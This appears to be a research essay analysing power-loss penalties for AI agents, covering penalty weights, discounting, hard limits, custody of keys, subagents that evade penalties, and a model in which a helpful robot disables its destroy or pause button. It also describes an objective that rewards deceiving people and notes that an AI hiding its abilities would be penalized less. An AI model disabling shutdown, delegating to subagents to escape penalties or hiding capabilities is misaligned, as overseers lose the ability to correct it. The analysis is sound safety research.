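This ratio has no upper limit, because the loss can be very small. If a trick gained the robot the same 0.5 but the resident lost only 0.001, deterring it would take a λ of 500. With any finite λ, the AI may still cause some small losses. If it can gain at most 1 per step, and its designers want to deter every loss above 0.01, they need a λ of at least 100.

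Each further reduction in risk can also require a larger penalty weight. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalize an agent for other players' power over it. They measure this power as the reward another player could take from the agent by turning hostile for one step. One of their games has the following thresholds.

| Action | Reward | Reward at risk | Optimal when |
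|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | λ < 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 < λ < 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 1.25 | 0.4 < λ < 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 < λ < 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | λ > 1 |

Each move down the table leaves the agent 0.5 worse off. The first move removes half of the original risk and requires a penalty weight of 0.2, while the last removes a tenth of the original risk and requires a weight of 1.

Li and Dennis also prove that penalizing this risk with weight λ is equivalent to assuming that another player will turn hostile with probability λ. At λ = 0.2, action A earns 3 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2, while action B earns 2.5 or 0 with the same probabilities, so both average 2. Designers of a power-loss penalty might choose λ similarly, by estimating how likely people are to need the options the AI would remove.

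### Partial charges in the fork

The same comparison gives the effect of a moderate penalty in the fork example. Suppose every end state except shutdown carries a penalty of c per step, all task rewards are random between 0 and 1, and the robot maximizes its average reward. The robot stays on if the highest of the k other rewards exceeds the shutdown reward, x, by more than c.

The best of k rewards is below a given number y only if all k of them are, which has probability y^k. For a given x, staying on is therefore optimal with probability 1 − (x + c)^k, or zero if x + c is more than 1. Averaging over x gives:

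probability that staying on is optimal = k/(k + 1) − c + c^(k+1)/(k + 1)

| Charge c | k = 3 | k = 9 | k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last term of the formula is small unless c is close to 1, so raising the charge by 0.1 usually lowers the probability of staying on by almost 0.1. A robot with more end states needs a larger charge, because at least one of its options probably has a reward close to 1. With three end states, a charge of about 0.25 makes staying on no more likely than shutdown, but with 99 the charge must be 0.49. The probability reaches zero only when the charge equals the full reward range.

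If the task rewards range up to 10, a penalty of 1 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.1 on the original scale. With k = 3, staying on is then optimal with probability 0.65. If the rewards range up to 100 and the penalty is still 1, the probability is 0.74.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* proposed capping the task reward, which limits how large the penalty has to be. The paper adds that the AI should be able to get close to the cap without much difficulty. If the robot can get a reward of 0.95 out of 1 without harming anyone, no harmful action can gain it more than 0.05, so any penalty above 0.05 deters it. If harmless work gets it only 0.2, the penalty may have to be 0.8.

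### How far ahead the AI looks

An AI with discount factor γ values a permanent gain of 0.1 per step at 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999. A one-time penalty of 50 deters an AI with γ = 0.99 but not one with γ = 0.999. A penalty of 0.2 per step that lasts as long as others' loss of power deters both, because its discounted total is 20 for the first AI and 200 for the second.

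*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough one-time penalty for failure always exists if rewards are bounded and failure follows within a fixed time once it becomes unavoidable. The paper mainly covers failures that end the task. If the AI continues after failing, the penalty must also outweigh the reward it collects afterwards, which grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

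Short-sighted AIs give little weight to late penalties. Suppose the robot gains 1 by pouring grease down the sink, and the drain blocks 20 steps later. To deter this, a one-time penalty at that point must be at least 1/γ²⁰, which is 1.2 at γ = 0.99, 8.2 at γ = 0.9 and over a million at γ = 0.5. A measure of power that included future effects would help, because the resident's measured power would fall as soon as the blockage became inevitable, and the penalty would come sooner.

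Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how large a charge must be if it repeats at every step. One of their examples is a car that is going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. It has not yet caused any harm, but it will do so within H steps whatever it does. In their model, the AI gets −C at every later step instead of its task reward. It avoids such situations if:

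C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards per step. If the AI keeps earning task rewards after the harm, as the robot in the flat does, the same algebra shows that the penalty per step must exceed (r_max − r_min)/γ^H. With no delay, this threshold is the whole reward range, as in the fork. With a range of 1 and a delay of ten steps, it is 1.11 at γ = 0.99 and 1.01 at γ = 0.999. An AI that looks further ahead therefore needs a slightly smaller repeated penalty, but a larger one-time penalty.

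The choice of baseline can also shrink the penalty unintentionally. Turner describes an AI that can disable its off switch within the next two steps. His penalty applies to changes in the AI's own abilities, and the only ability that counts here is staying on, worth 1 per step. If the baseline is waiting one step, disabling the switch now makes a difference of only 1, because the AI could still disable it on the next step. If the baseline is being off for good, the difference is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996.

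### The cost of too much weight

A very large penalty weight, λ, can stop an agent from doing its task. In Turner's experiments, two versions of his penalty made the agent leave its off switch alone only when λ was above 1. But at any λ above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because its reward for getting there, 1 − λ, was negative. For those two versions, no value of λ both protected the switch and left the agent useful in the other tests.

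A common suggestion, which *Low impact agency* (2023) repeats, is to start with a penalty weight so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI completes its task. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* warns that the designers might lower the weight in a million small steps without any effect, and the next step might lead straight to dangerous behaviour.

The ratio of gain to loss explains how this could happen. Suppose that washing dishes gives the robot a reward of 1 per step and reduces the resident's measured power by 0.05, because the robot is in the way at the sink. The ratio is 20. Taking over the whole building would give it a reward of 1,000 per step and reduce the tenants' measured power by 10 in total, a ratio of 100. As the designers lower λ, the robot does nothing until λ falls below 100, and then it takes over the building, so there is no value of λ at which it only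 washes the dishes.

Capping the task reward at 1 per step solves the problem in this example. Taking over the building then earns no more than washing dishes and reduces others' power 200 times as much, so the robot washes dishes at every penalty weight below 20.

Even with a cap, the AI can jump from doing nothing to doing too much. Suppose the robot can leave all the doors open, close one for a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 0.5, or close them all for a gain of 1 and a loss of 1. It closes them all when λ is below 1 and leaves them all open when λ is above 1. It never closes just one, although the resident might prefer that compromise.

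*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* raises the more basic worry that people might notice and discuss anything useful the AI does, which would give every useful action a large impact. A power-loss penalty is less vulnerable to this because it ignores any effect that leaves nobody with less power.

Too much weight can also make the AI interfere with others. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, an AI and Bob each have a shortest route to an exit that leads through Alice's garden, and Alice loses 20 points if anyone tramples her flowers. If the AI gives Alice's reward a weight of 0, it walks through the garden. At a weight of 1 it goes round, and at 10 it also gives up 50 points to build a fence that forces Bob to go round. Because the fence saves Alice 20 points, building it is worthwhile for the AI only if the weight is above 2.5. A power-loss penalty could also lead the AI to build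 the fence if it compared Alice's situation with the starting state, because Bob's trampling would then count against the AI.

If the penalty applies only when the AI finishes, a high weight gives the AI a reason never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal AI still finishes if it can, provided that it loses reward at every step and does not discount the future. The guarantee fails with discounting. At γ = 0.9, losing 1 point per step forever amounts to a discounted loss of only 10, so an AI facing a penalty of 20 at the end does better by never finishing.

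### No common scale

The right λ also depends on the units. Multiplying all task rewards by 10 doesn't change which policy is best for the task, but it makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to those rewards. Turner reduces this problem for his penalty by dividing it by the AI's total ability to pursue the other goals, which gives λ a similar meaning in different environments.

Adding up different people's losses also requires a common scale, and Alamdari and colleagues note that weights to correct for differences in scale may be hard to find.

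Even on a common scale, different situations need different weights. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calculates the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep, giving away the rest, while all of them still prefer to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, each player can keep up to two thirds. At that share, a player gives the other's reward half as much weight as its own, which matches the earlier threshold of λ = 1/2. In Craft World, the first agent could keep as much as 90/91 of its reward and still return the key.

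A weight tuned in Craft World would therefore be far too low for the prisoner's dilemma. Designers who do not know which situations the AI will face have to set the weight high enough for the worst one and accept that the AI will refuse some useful work in the others.

### Hard limits

Designers could instead limit how much power others may lose and let the AI maximize its task reward within that limit. No increase in task reward could then justify exceeding the limit, whatever the reward range or discount factor.

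Massiani and colleagues show that if a rule forbids an AI from entering certain states, and the AI can obey it, every sufficiently large penalty for entering those states gives the same optimal policies as the rule. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because the AI can always avoid it. They warn that in practice a very large penalty may make an AI explore poorly while it learns. The result also doesn't cover useful work that slightly reduces others' power, such as washing dishes while blocking someone's way.

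A penalty cannot reliably replace a limit that allows some harm. Suppose the resident accepts a locked kitchen on one day in ten. The robot locks the door every day if λ is below 1.67 and never locks it if λ is above 1.67. At exactly 1.67, the robot does equally well however often it locks the door, so it has no reason to choose one day in ten. Massiani and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

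Sometimes no action satisfies a limit on the loss of human power. Heitzig and Potham note this possible problem with requiring that long-term human power never decrease or never fall below its starting level. If a person breaks a leg, their power may drop below the limit whatever the AI does. A limit may also become impossible to meet because of something the AI did earlier. For example, a car going too fast to avoid a pedestrian has not yet broken a rule against hitting pedestrians, but it can no longer obey that rule. The AI therefore has to avoid both the forbidden states and every state that inevitably leads to them.

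Methods for learning under hard limits usually assume that some policy satisfies those limits. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) makes this assumption, and its strictest guarantee also requires the AI to know such a policy in advance. The paper says such knowledge is common in practice because doing nothing usually breaks no limit. Whether doing nothing satisfies a limit on power loss depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what would have happened without the AI, doing nothing from the start causes no loss by definition. If the baseline is the starting state, doing nothing may still break the limit.

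Uncertainty can make a limit too strict even when safe actions exist. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) proposes letting an AI take only actions it can verify as safe with high probability. As its model of the world becomes less accurate, fewer actions pass this test, until the AI refuses to act at all. A weighted penalty is less restrictive. If a trip to the shop has a one-in-a-million chance of reducing somebody's measured power by 0.5, the expected penalty is only 0.00005 even at λ = 100.

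Designers can also rank the AI's objectives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts obedience first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, the task reward. The weights differ by enough that no gain on a lower objective can outweigh a loss on a higher one. If every action reduces somebody's power, an AI with this ranking can still choose the smallest reduction, whereas a hard limit would leave it with no permitted action.

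How large the differences between the weights must be still depends on how far ahead the AI looks. A task reward of up to 1 per step can add up to 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so a weight large enough at γ = 0.99 may be too small at γ = 0.999. The paper's proofs assume fixed differences, and the paper suggests that future versions could enlarge them as γ approaches 1.

A strict ranking that put others' power above the task would also stop the robot from washing dishes, because no number of clean dishes could justify reducing the resident's measured power by 0.05. To make the robot useful, its designers would have to permit losses up to some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 per person, an AI that dealt with a million people could take that much power from each of them without breaking the rule.

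## Gaining resources while others' measured power stays intact

Even a penalty weight high enough to deter every measured loss has no effect on gains that cause no measured loss. The argument for the penalty assumes, as its fifth premise, that no such gain serves the AI's goal better than going without extra power. In the fork example, with h unpenalized ways of staying on, at least h/(h + 1) of the reward functions in each orbit favoured staying on, ties aside, so even a few useful gains of this kind would undermine the premise.

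### Four kinds of gain

Suppose the household robot now works for a whole building, and each tenant's measured power depends on the rooms and services they can use. The robot could gain power in at least four ways without lowering any tenant's measured power.

The robot could take resources that nobody uses yet. An unused storeroom in the basement might be useful to a tenant in a few years, but if the measure covers only the next month and nobody could clear the room in that time, the robot can occupy it without a penalty.

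The robot could develop new capabilities. If it learns to pick locks, every tenant can still enter the same rooms as before. The tenants' measured power falls only if the robot uses the skill to keep somebody out, or if the measure accounts for what the robot could do with it.

The robot could become an intermediary that others depend on. If it does everyone's shopping so cheaply that the corner shop closes, the tenants can still get bread whenever they want, but only from the robot.

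The robot could also gain resources so much faster than the tenants that their unchanged holdings count for less when they later compete with it. Say the building auctions a parking space every month, a tenant can bid up to 100, and the robot can bid up to 50. If the robot's budget grows by 10% a month, it reaches 107 after eight months, and the tenant can no longer be sure of getting the space. The tenant's 100 still buys everything else it did before. A measure of the tenant's power over the next six months would show no loss for the first two months, and would show one after that only if it included the robot's future bids.

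### The custody example

A person holds the keys to four rooms, and an AI takes three of them but lends them back whenever the person asks. Whether this counts as a loss of power for the person depends on what the measure assumes the AI will do later.

As in the earlier examples, each room has a random reward between 0 and 1, so the best of k rooms is worth k/(k + 1) on average. Being shut out of every room is worth 0. The baseline is the person's power in a world without the AI, which is 4/5.

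| Assumed conduct of the AI | Rooms the person can enter | Measured power | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps lending the keys | 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Opposes the person | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The last row supposes that the AI is strong enough to take the fourth key as well.

Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's chance of attaining each goal from the policy that the AI actually follows, so custody doesn't reduce the person's measured power as long as the AI will keep lending promptly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* points out that measures based on reachable states can miss a loss of influence when other agents provide the access, whereas empowerment depends on the person's own actions. If the AI moves the person from room to room on its own schedule, the person still reaches every room, but their empowerment is 0 because their actions make no difference.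 Empowerment doesn't fall in the custody example, because asking for a key is also an action, and four requests that lead to four rooms count as much as four keys.

Custody can also serve the AI's goal. In the flat, the penalty at λ = 2 made the robot leave the kitchen door open and accept interruptions, earning 0.5 per step. If the robot holds the key instead, and having to ask makes the resident come in half as often, it earns 0.75 per step on average. The resident could still come in at any time by asking, so a measure that assumes the robot will keep lending the key registers no loss of power, and the penalty leads the robot to control the key instead of locking the door.

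### The dilemma

If we assume that the AI will cooperate, we therefore overlook the person's dependence on it. If we instead assume that the AI will oppose the person, the problem is that the person's measured power falls before the robot takes any keys. A robot strong enough to take the fourth key could have taken all four before it touched any of them, so the person's measured power was already 0, and taking custody of three keys lowers it no further. The loss of 0.8 occurs when the robot becomes strong enough to take the keys, or when its designers switch it on if it is already that strong. The penalty then treats a robot that holds the keys the same as an equally strong robot that leaves them alone.

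This in effect penalizes the AI's own power, or at least its power to obstruct people. When a robot tries to minimize a person's reward, the two are in a constant-sum game, where one side's gain in power equals the other's loss if both play optimally.

Some improvements, such as washing dishes faster, would still not be penalized. But general abilities tend to be useful for obstructing people too. A robot that can move a refrigerator can block a door with it, and one that can let in a tenant who has lost their keys can probably keep a tenant out. A power-loss penalty was supposed to let the AI become more useful without being penalized, but under the hostile assumption it would often penalize the AI for doing so.

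Designers willing to penalize the AI's own power could do so directly. Turner told Filan on AXRP that with a very capable AI he would worry less about broken vases than about the AI taking power from people. He thought there might be a way to penalize the AI for greatly increasing its ability to pursue its main goal without penalizing it for simply making widgets. However, he was leaning toward thinking that there is no clean way to stop an AI from wanting power within the framework of utility maximization.

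### Looking further ahead

One reply is to measure people's power over a longer period, so that taking the storeroom counts as the loss of a future option. How much that loss counts depends heavily on the discount factor γ. If a tenant could start using the room in five years, the option has a weight of 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.002, when γ = 0.9 per month, and about 0.55 when γ = 0.99.

Designers also have to decide how to count an option that many people could take but only one can have. Suppose each of twenty tenants could get a room if the others did not try for it. If the room is taken from them, a simple measure counts twenty lost rooms, but a measure that gives each tenant a one-in-twenty chance of getting it counts only one.

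Heitzig and Potham's preference for reliable options has the opposite effect. Their exponent of 2 squares each probability, so a one-in-twenty chance of getting the storeroom counts as 1/400 of a certain option. A tenant with four other rooms who loses that chance loses log₂(4.0025/4), or about 0.0009 bits, of power. The total for all twenty tenants is 0.018 bits. If one tenant had been certain of getting the storeroom, that tenant would have lost 0.32 bits. An AI using this measure could therefore take shared, unclaimed resources for a very small penalty.

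Measuring power over a longer horizon would capture the effects of the parking auctions, but it does little about custody. If the AI will always lend the keys, people's measured power stays intact over any horizon. A longer horizon also requires a forecast of what people will be able to use. Nobody can list all the future uses of a material that has no use today, and if designers treat every material as potentially valuable, the AI is penalized for almost everything it consumes.

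### Assuming a small chance of failure

To discourage dependence on the AI, Heitzig and Potham propose that designers build into its world model a small chance, at each step, that the AI will break down and do nothing from then on. If this chance is 1%, the person's expected measured power in the custody example is 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.797, a loss of 0.003. Custody gains the robot 0.25 per step, so it remains worthwhile unless λ is above 83.

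But the chance of a breakdown accumulates. At 1% a month, the AI has a 70% chance of having failed after ten years. If the measure covers what the person will be able to do then, the expected loss is 0.21, and a λ of 1.2 is enough to deter custody. Assuming failures and using a long horizon therefore deter custody much better together than separately. Heitzig and Potham suggest a failure rate above 1 − γ, where γ is the AI's own discount factor. At γ = 0.99 per step, such an AI expects to fail within about 100 steps, which is roughly how far ahead it gives outcomes much weight.

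They also describe a harsher version, in which the AI assumes a small chance that it will become corrupted and start to minimize human power. This version again penalizes capability, but more mildly. At a 1% chance, a robot that could shut one resident out of every room causes an expected loss of 0.008. With λ = 2, its penalty is 0.016 per step, too little to stop it washing dishes. An AI that could do the same to a million people would be penalized 16,000 per step. The penalty thus grows with the number of people the AI could overpower, and designers can adjust it by changing the assumed chance of corruption. To calculate it, they need to know what the AI could do if it tried, so an AI that hid its abilities would be penalized less.

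### Charging for dependence directly

Designers could instead define dependence as the person's power with the AI's help minus their power without it. In the custody example, this is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. But suppose the AI leaves the four keys alone and opens a fifth room that the person can enter only with its help. Their power rises to 5/6, or about 0.83, and would return to 0.80 if the AI stopped helping. The definition gives a dependence of 0.03, although the person is no worse off than if the AI had never existed.

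Designers can avoid penalizing such help by comparing the person's power without the AI's help to their power in a world that never had the AI. The fifth room then adds no penalty, while custody still adds a penalty of 0.30. This comparison is the same as the power-loss penalty if we assume the AI does nothing from now on.

That version is best at detecting intermediaries, including the robot whose cheap deliveries closed the corner shop. It also penalizes some changes that people may be happy with. A resident who lets the robot cook for ten years may forget how to cook, and would then have less power without the robot than if they had never had one. The formula cannot determine whether this is a harm to prevent or an ordinary effect of useful technology, so people have to judge that separately.

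This version assumes that the AI does nothing, which includes picking no locks and making no bids. It therefore misses the other ways of gaining power unless the AI has already taken something from someone by using them. The table below shows when each assumption produces a measured loss.

| Gain | AI keeps to its plans | AI does nothing | AI turns hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking unused resources | If it will refuse to share them within the horizon | If people could have used them within the horizon | If they help it to obstruct people |
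| Creating new capabilities | If it will use them against people | No loss | If they help it to obstruct people |
| Becoming an intermediary | If it will stop serving people | If people can no longer manage without it | If people could have resisted it before |
| Outgrowing others | If it will compete with them within the horizon | No loss | If it can now defeat or outbid them |

### Interference and domination

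If the AI never refuses a request, the person in the custody example may seem to have lost only some convenience. Political philosophers have argued over a similar question about freedom. If freedom is the absence of interference, slaves whose master leaves them alone have a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people find this deeply counterintuitive.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, defends the alternative view that freedom is the absence of domination, which he defines as subjection to another person's will, even a benevolent one. He starts from Isaiah Berlin's image of free choice as a set of open doors. Berlin insisted that every door must be open, not just the one a person wants to use, because otherwise prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Measures of power that average over many goals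 meet this requirement, since locking the kitchen lowers the resident's measured power even if they no longer want to cook.

Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut the doors at will. Otherwise, people get through only because the doorkeeper lets them, and Pettit calls the doorkeeper's power standby control. An AI that holds three of a person's four keys has this kind of control. A measure that assumes the AI will keep lending the keys counts the doors as open and misses the AI's ability to shut them.

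The loss has practical effects even if the AI never refuses anyone. By Pettit's test, people are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A resident who needs the robot to get into the study has a reason not to annoy it, and perhaps not to switch it off. If the measure counted combinations of goals, part of this loss would show up even on the assumption that the AI keeps lending the keys. With all four keys, the person can be in any of four rooms with the AI on or off, which makes eight combinations. Under custody, only one room is available with the AI off, which leaves five.

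According to Pettit, domination comes in degrees and depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the other party to interfere. As a compromise, designers could assume that the AI turns hostile but count only the interference it could carry out with little difficulty or risk to itself. A robot strong enough to break down doors would then add little to the penalty if a separate system would stop it within seconds. The AI could also lower its penalty by accepting such checks, for example by leaving copies of the keys with a neighbour. Heitzig and Potham prove, in a simple model with one perfectly rational person, that an AI with their objective does at least as well if it commits in advance to how it will act, because the person can then plan around it.

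The compromise is less clear about an AI whose resources outgrow everyone else's. Pettit accepts differences in wealth and influence as long as everyone can pass the eye test, though he expects this to require substantial redistribution. On his view, the tenants lose if the robot can use its larger budget to interfere with them unchecked, but not merely because the budget is larger.

### Whose possible hostility counts

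One objection to Pettit also applies to the hostile assumption. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that people need the power to resist their government to be free from its domination, but that this power also lets them dominate any individual. In the building, tenants who could jointly overpower the robot could also jointly lock out a neighbour.

Ingham and Lovett (2019) describe the difficulty as a dilemma about coordination. If the mere possibility that people might act together gives a group an ability, then countless groups dominate everyone else. They argue that the dilemma is only apparent and offer a new interpretation of domination to resolve it. Lovett and Pettit reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) that Simpson's argument fails once republican ideas are properly understood.

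To measure power, designers have to assume something about how everyone will behave. If they assume that all other people might unite against each person, almost nobody has any measured power to lose, and the penalty stops working. They can instead assume that only the AI is hostile and model everyone else realistically. But they would then have to justify treating the AI differently from a group of people with the same abilities, perhaps because they know much less about the AI's goals.

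### Whether harmless gains need a charge

Some people would object to closing these gaps, on the grounds that if others truly lose nothing, an AI's gain in power harms nobody and penalizing it only stops the AI from doing useful things. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem when its power grows along with people's own.

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) argues that domination by the right kind of AI might not be bad. Luck imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten it. The attack goes ahead if a friendly AI is unable to act against people's interests, but an AI that can overrule people stops it. Luck prefers the future in which the AI stops the attack, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with interference for the right reasons. He compares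 the AI's power to that of parents, which their children cannot check.

His argument depends on the AI's motives, and he says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligent AI would be the right kind of agent. Designers who were confident of that would have little need for a power-loss penalty. For designers who are unsure, a gain that harms nobody today can still matter because it increases the damage the AI could do if its goals turned out to be wrong. The objection is much stronger against penalizing every new capability, since that would also deprive people of the cures and inventions a well-motivated AI could offer.

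### Power placed in a subagent

An AI might also avoid a penalty by building another agent to hold power for it. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong shows how this defeats some penalties on an AI's own abilities. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button and a penalty for becoming better able to reach a red button than if it had done nothing. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a long detour.

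The robot can avoid the penalty by building a second robot that walks straight to the blue button, because the first robot stays where it is and its own ability to reach the red button doesn't change. This works only if the second robot ignores orders to go to the red button, since otherwise the first robot's abilities would include giving that order. More generally, Armstrong says that an agent can escape a penalty on its future options by restricting those options. For example, a robot that made itself unable to turn while walking could take the short route without building a second robot.

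This argument doesn't carry over directly to a penalty on other people's losses. If a subagent locks the resident out of the kitchen, the resident's measured power falls as much as if the AI had locked the door itself. If the baseline is continued inaction, the penalty applies for as long as the door stays locked, so an AI that foresees this gains nothing by having a subagent lock it.

If the baseline is inaction for one step, an AI can avoid the penalty by delegating to a subagent. Once the subagent is running, the AI does nothing, which matches the baseline, so the penalty can apply only when the AI activates the subagent. Armstrong has the subagent stand still for its first two turns, which avoids a penalty based only on the next turn. Similarly, a subagent that waited eleven steps before locking the door would avoid a penalty based on the resident's power over the next ten.

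Armstrong's subagents can also behave differently depending on whether the AI does what the measure assumes. A subagent in the flat could leave the kitchen open to a resident who walks straight there, but lock it as soon as the resident hesitates. As with the keypad on the kitchen door, the resident's POWER would stay the same, but a measure that allows for human error could detect the loss.

Subagents make assumptions about the AI's conduct harder to rely on. Suppose the AI puts the three keys in a machine that lends them on request. If the measure assumes that the AI does nothing, the machine keeps lending, the person can enter four rooms, and the loss of 0.30 disappears. The hostile assumption gives the same result if the AI can't reprogram the machine. Counting no loss may be fair if the machine is as simple as a key cabinet, but not if the AI has programmed it to refuse requests at a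 crucial moment. Designers therefore have to decide which machines count as part of the AI. Armstrong doubts that anyone can draw this line clearly, because a subagent with fixed programming has no more choice about where it goes than a rolling boulder.

A power-loss penalty must also specify which agents it protects. If it protects every artificial agent, switching off a subagent counts as a loss of power, and the AI can create agents that the penalty discourages it from shutting down. If the penalty also gives credit for increases in power, the AI can offset the harm it does to people by empowering its own creations. Designers can avoid both problems by protecting only people, which doesn't require them to define a subagent.

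## When protecting others' power gives an AI reasons to keep its own

Even a penalty that protects only people's power can give an AI a reason to stay on. If a resident can do more with a household robot than without it, switching the robot off reduces what the resident can do, and a robot penalized for such losses will try to avoid them. This reason comes from the penalty that designers added to make the AI safer, not from the AI's task.

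### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham study this problem in a model with one person and one robot. The robot's only objective is to increase the person's power, and the person can attain more goals while the robot is active than while it is paused or after it is destroyed. The robot decides whether a pause button and a destroy button work. According to their Proposition 10, for most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It also disables the pause button if pausing or destruction is too likely, or if its help makes too much difference.

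In their numerical example, the person can effectively attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, and γ = 0.99. Each working button adds one more goal. The robot expects the person to keep it paused for a share p of the time and to press the destroy button, if that button works, with probability q at each step. In the simplest version of the objective, each step scores −1 divided by the number of goals the person can attain. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, their formulas give the following discounted averages.

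| Working buttons | Goals while active | Goals while paused | Goals after destruction | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – | −0.01000 |
| Pause only | 101 | 91 | – | −0.00995 |
| Both | 102 | 92 | 90 | −0.01048 |

The robot therefore leaves only the pause button working. That button gives the person one extra goal all the time and takes away ten during pauses, so it is worth having if pauses are rare, and the robot disables it once p exceeds about 1/11. This limit is lower when the robot is more useful. If the person could attain only 10 goals without the robot, instead of 90, the limit would fall to about one step in 800.

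Destruction permanently takes ten goals away from the person, so at p = 0.05 the robot leaves the destroy button working only if the person is almost certain never to press it (q below about 0.0009).

The model assumes that the robot's help is good for the person and that the robot's behavior does not affect how likely people are to press the destroy button. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) instead studies a robot that knows its estimate of what is valuable may be wrong. If people pressed the button only when the robot was reducing their options, pressing it would never lower their power, and a robot that knew this would have no reason to disable it.

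### The key and the door

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the objective in a small simulated grid. A locked door stands between a person and the square they want to reach. Only the robot can open the door, and it doesn't know which square the person wants, so it treats every open square as a possible goal.

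The robot learned in two phases. It first learned how the person would act for each possible goal, assuming that the person expects the worst action the robot has not ruled out. It then learned its own policy by trial and error, with a reward based only on the person's measured power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. It learned to assign the highest values to actions that opened up squares the person could not reach before.

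The experiment measured whether the robot would help without knowing the person's goal. The experiment had no pause or destroy button, so the predictions about shutdown come only from the calculation. But the grid illustrates where the incentive comes from, since destroying the robot before it reached the key would leave the person locked in.

### Gaining more power than the person

Heitzig and Potham also expect their robot to gain power as a by-product of helping. If it does research and shares its findings, some may be useful only to the robot because people can't understand them.

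In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot opens a row of boxes full of switches, and each switch controls one aspect of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that the person can't use would delay opening the next box. The robot therefore gains more power from each box than the person does, though both gain some.

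Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem, since people are gaining power too. In a variant of the example, the next box becomes available only after the robot has flipped the switches it kept. The robot then flips them without knowing how the person would want those aspects of the world to be, so this gain is harder to call harmless.

A power-loss penalty would not make the robot open the boxes, because it does not reward increases in the person's power. But if the robot's task gave it another reason to open them, the penalty would not discourage doing so, since the person's measured power never falls.

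### Steering people's beliefs

The objective can also reward deception. In another example from the 2025 paper, two people each choose whether to push ahead or hold back. Their chances of reaching their goals are as follows.

| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both push ahead | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Only the first pushes ahead | 1 | 1/3 |
| Only the second pushes ahead | 1/3 | 1 |
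| Both hold back | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Each person can push ahead or hold back, and does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If both predict each other correctly, one pushes ahead and the other holds back, so their chances are 1 and 1/3. If the robot convinces each person that the other will push ahead, both hold back and each has a chance of 3/4. The robot prefers this outcome because the chances are more equal and their total is higher. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging such deception by penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and how they behave.

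A penalty on losses, by contrast, discourages the AI both from deceiving people and from correcting their mistakes. If two people's baseline chances are 1 and 1/3, deceiving both lowers the first person's chance to 3/4, and the AI is penalized. But if they already hold the false beliefs, telling them the truth lowers the second person's chance from 3/4 to 1/3, and the AI is penalized for that too.

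### When a penalty counts shutdown as a loss

Heitzig and Potham's objective rewards every increase in human power, so their robot always has a reason to stay able to help. A power-loss penalty gives no credit for help that raises people's power above the baseline. Whether the penalty discourages shutdown depends on whether that baseline includes the AI's help.

Suppose the resident's measured power is 0.8 with the robot and would be 0.6 if they had never had one. With a baseline of 0.6, shutdown causes no loss. But the baseline might be 0.8, because the designers chose a starting state in which the robot was already at work or a reference policy under which it helps. Shutdown then causes a loss of 0.2, which at λ = 2 is a penalty of 0.4 per step. Dependence can also make shutdown cause a loss, even with a baseline of 0.6. If the resident has forgotten how to cook and now has a power of only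 0.5 without the robot, the loss is 0.1. These losses give the AI a reason to avoid shutdown only if its objective covers what happens after shutdown or applies the penalty when shutdown occurs.

Heitzig and Potham describe a rule of their own that has this problem. The robot would pursue some other task, but it could take only actions that leave expected long-term human power at least as high as if that power stayed at its present level forever. The present level includes the power people get from the robot's help. In the button example, the rule would forbid the robot from accepting destruction, because that would permanently cut the number of goals the person can achieve from 100 to 90.

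The result about the pause button also holds when the robot is penalized for each goal the person loses, relative to a baseline of 101 goals with the robot's help and a working pause button. The person loses one goal at every step if the robot disables the button, and ten goals for a share p of the time if the robot leaves it working. If the robot considers only the penalty, it disables the button when p is above 1/10.

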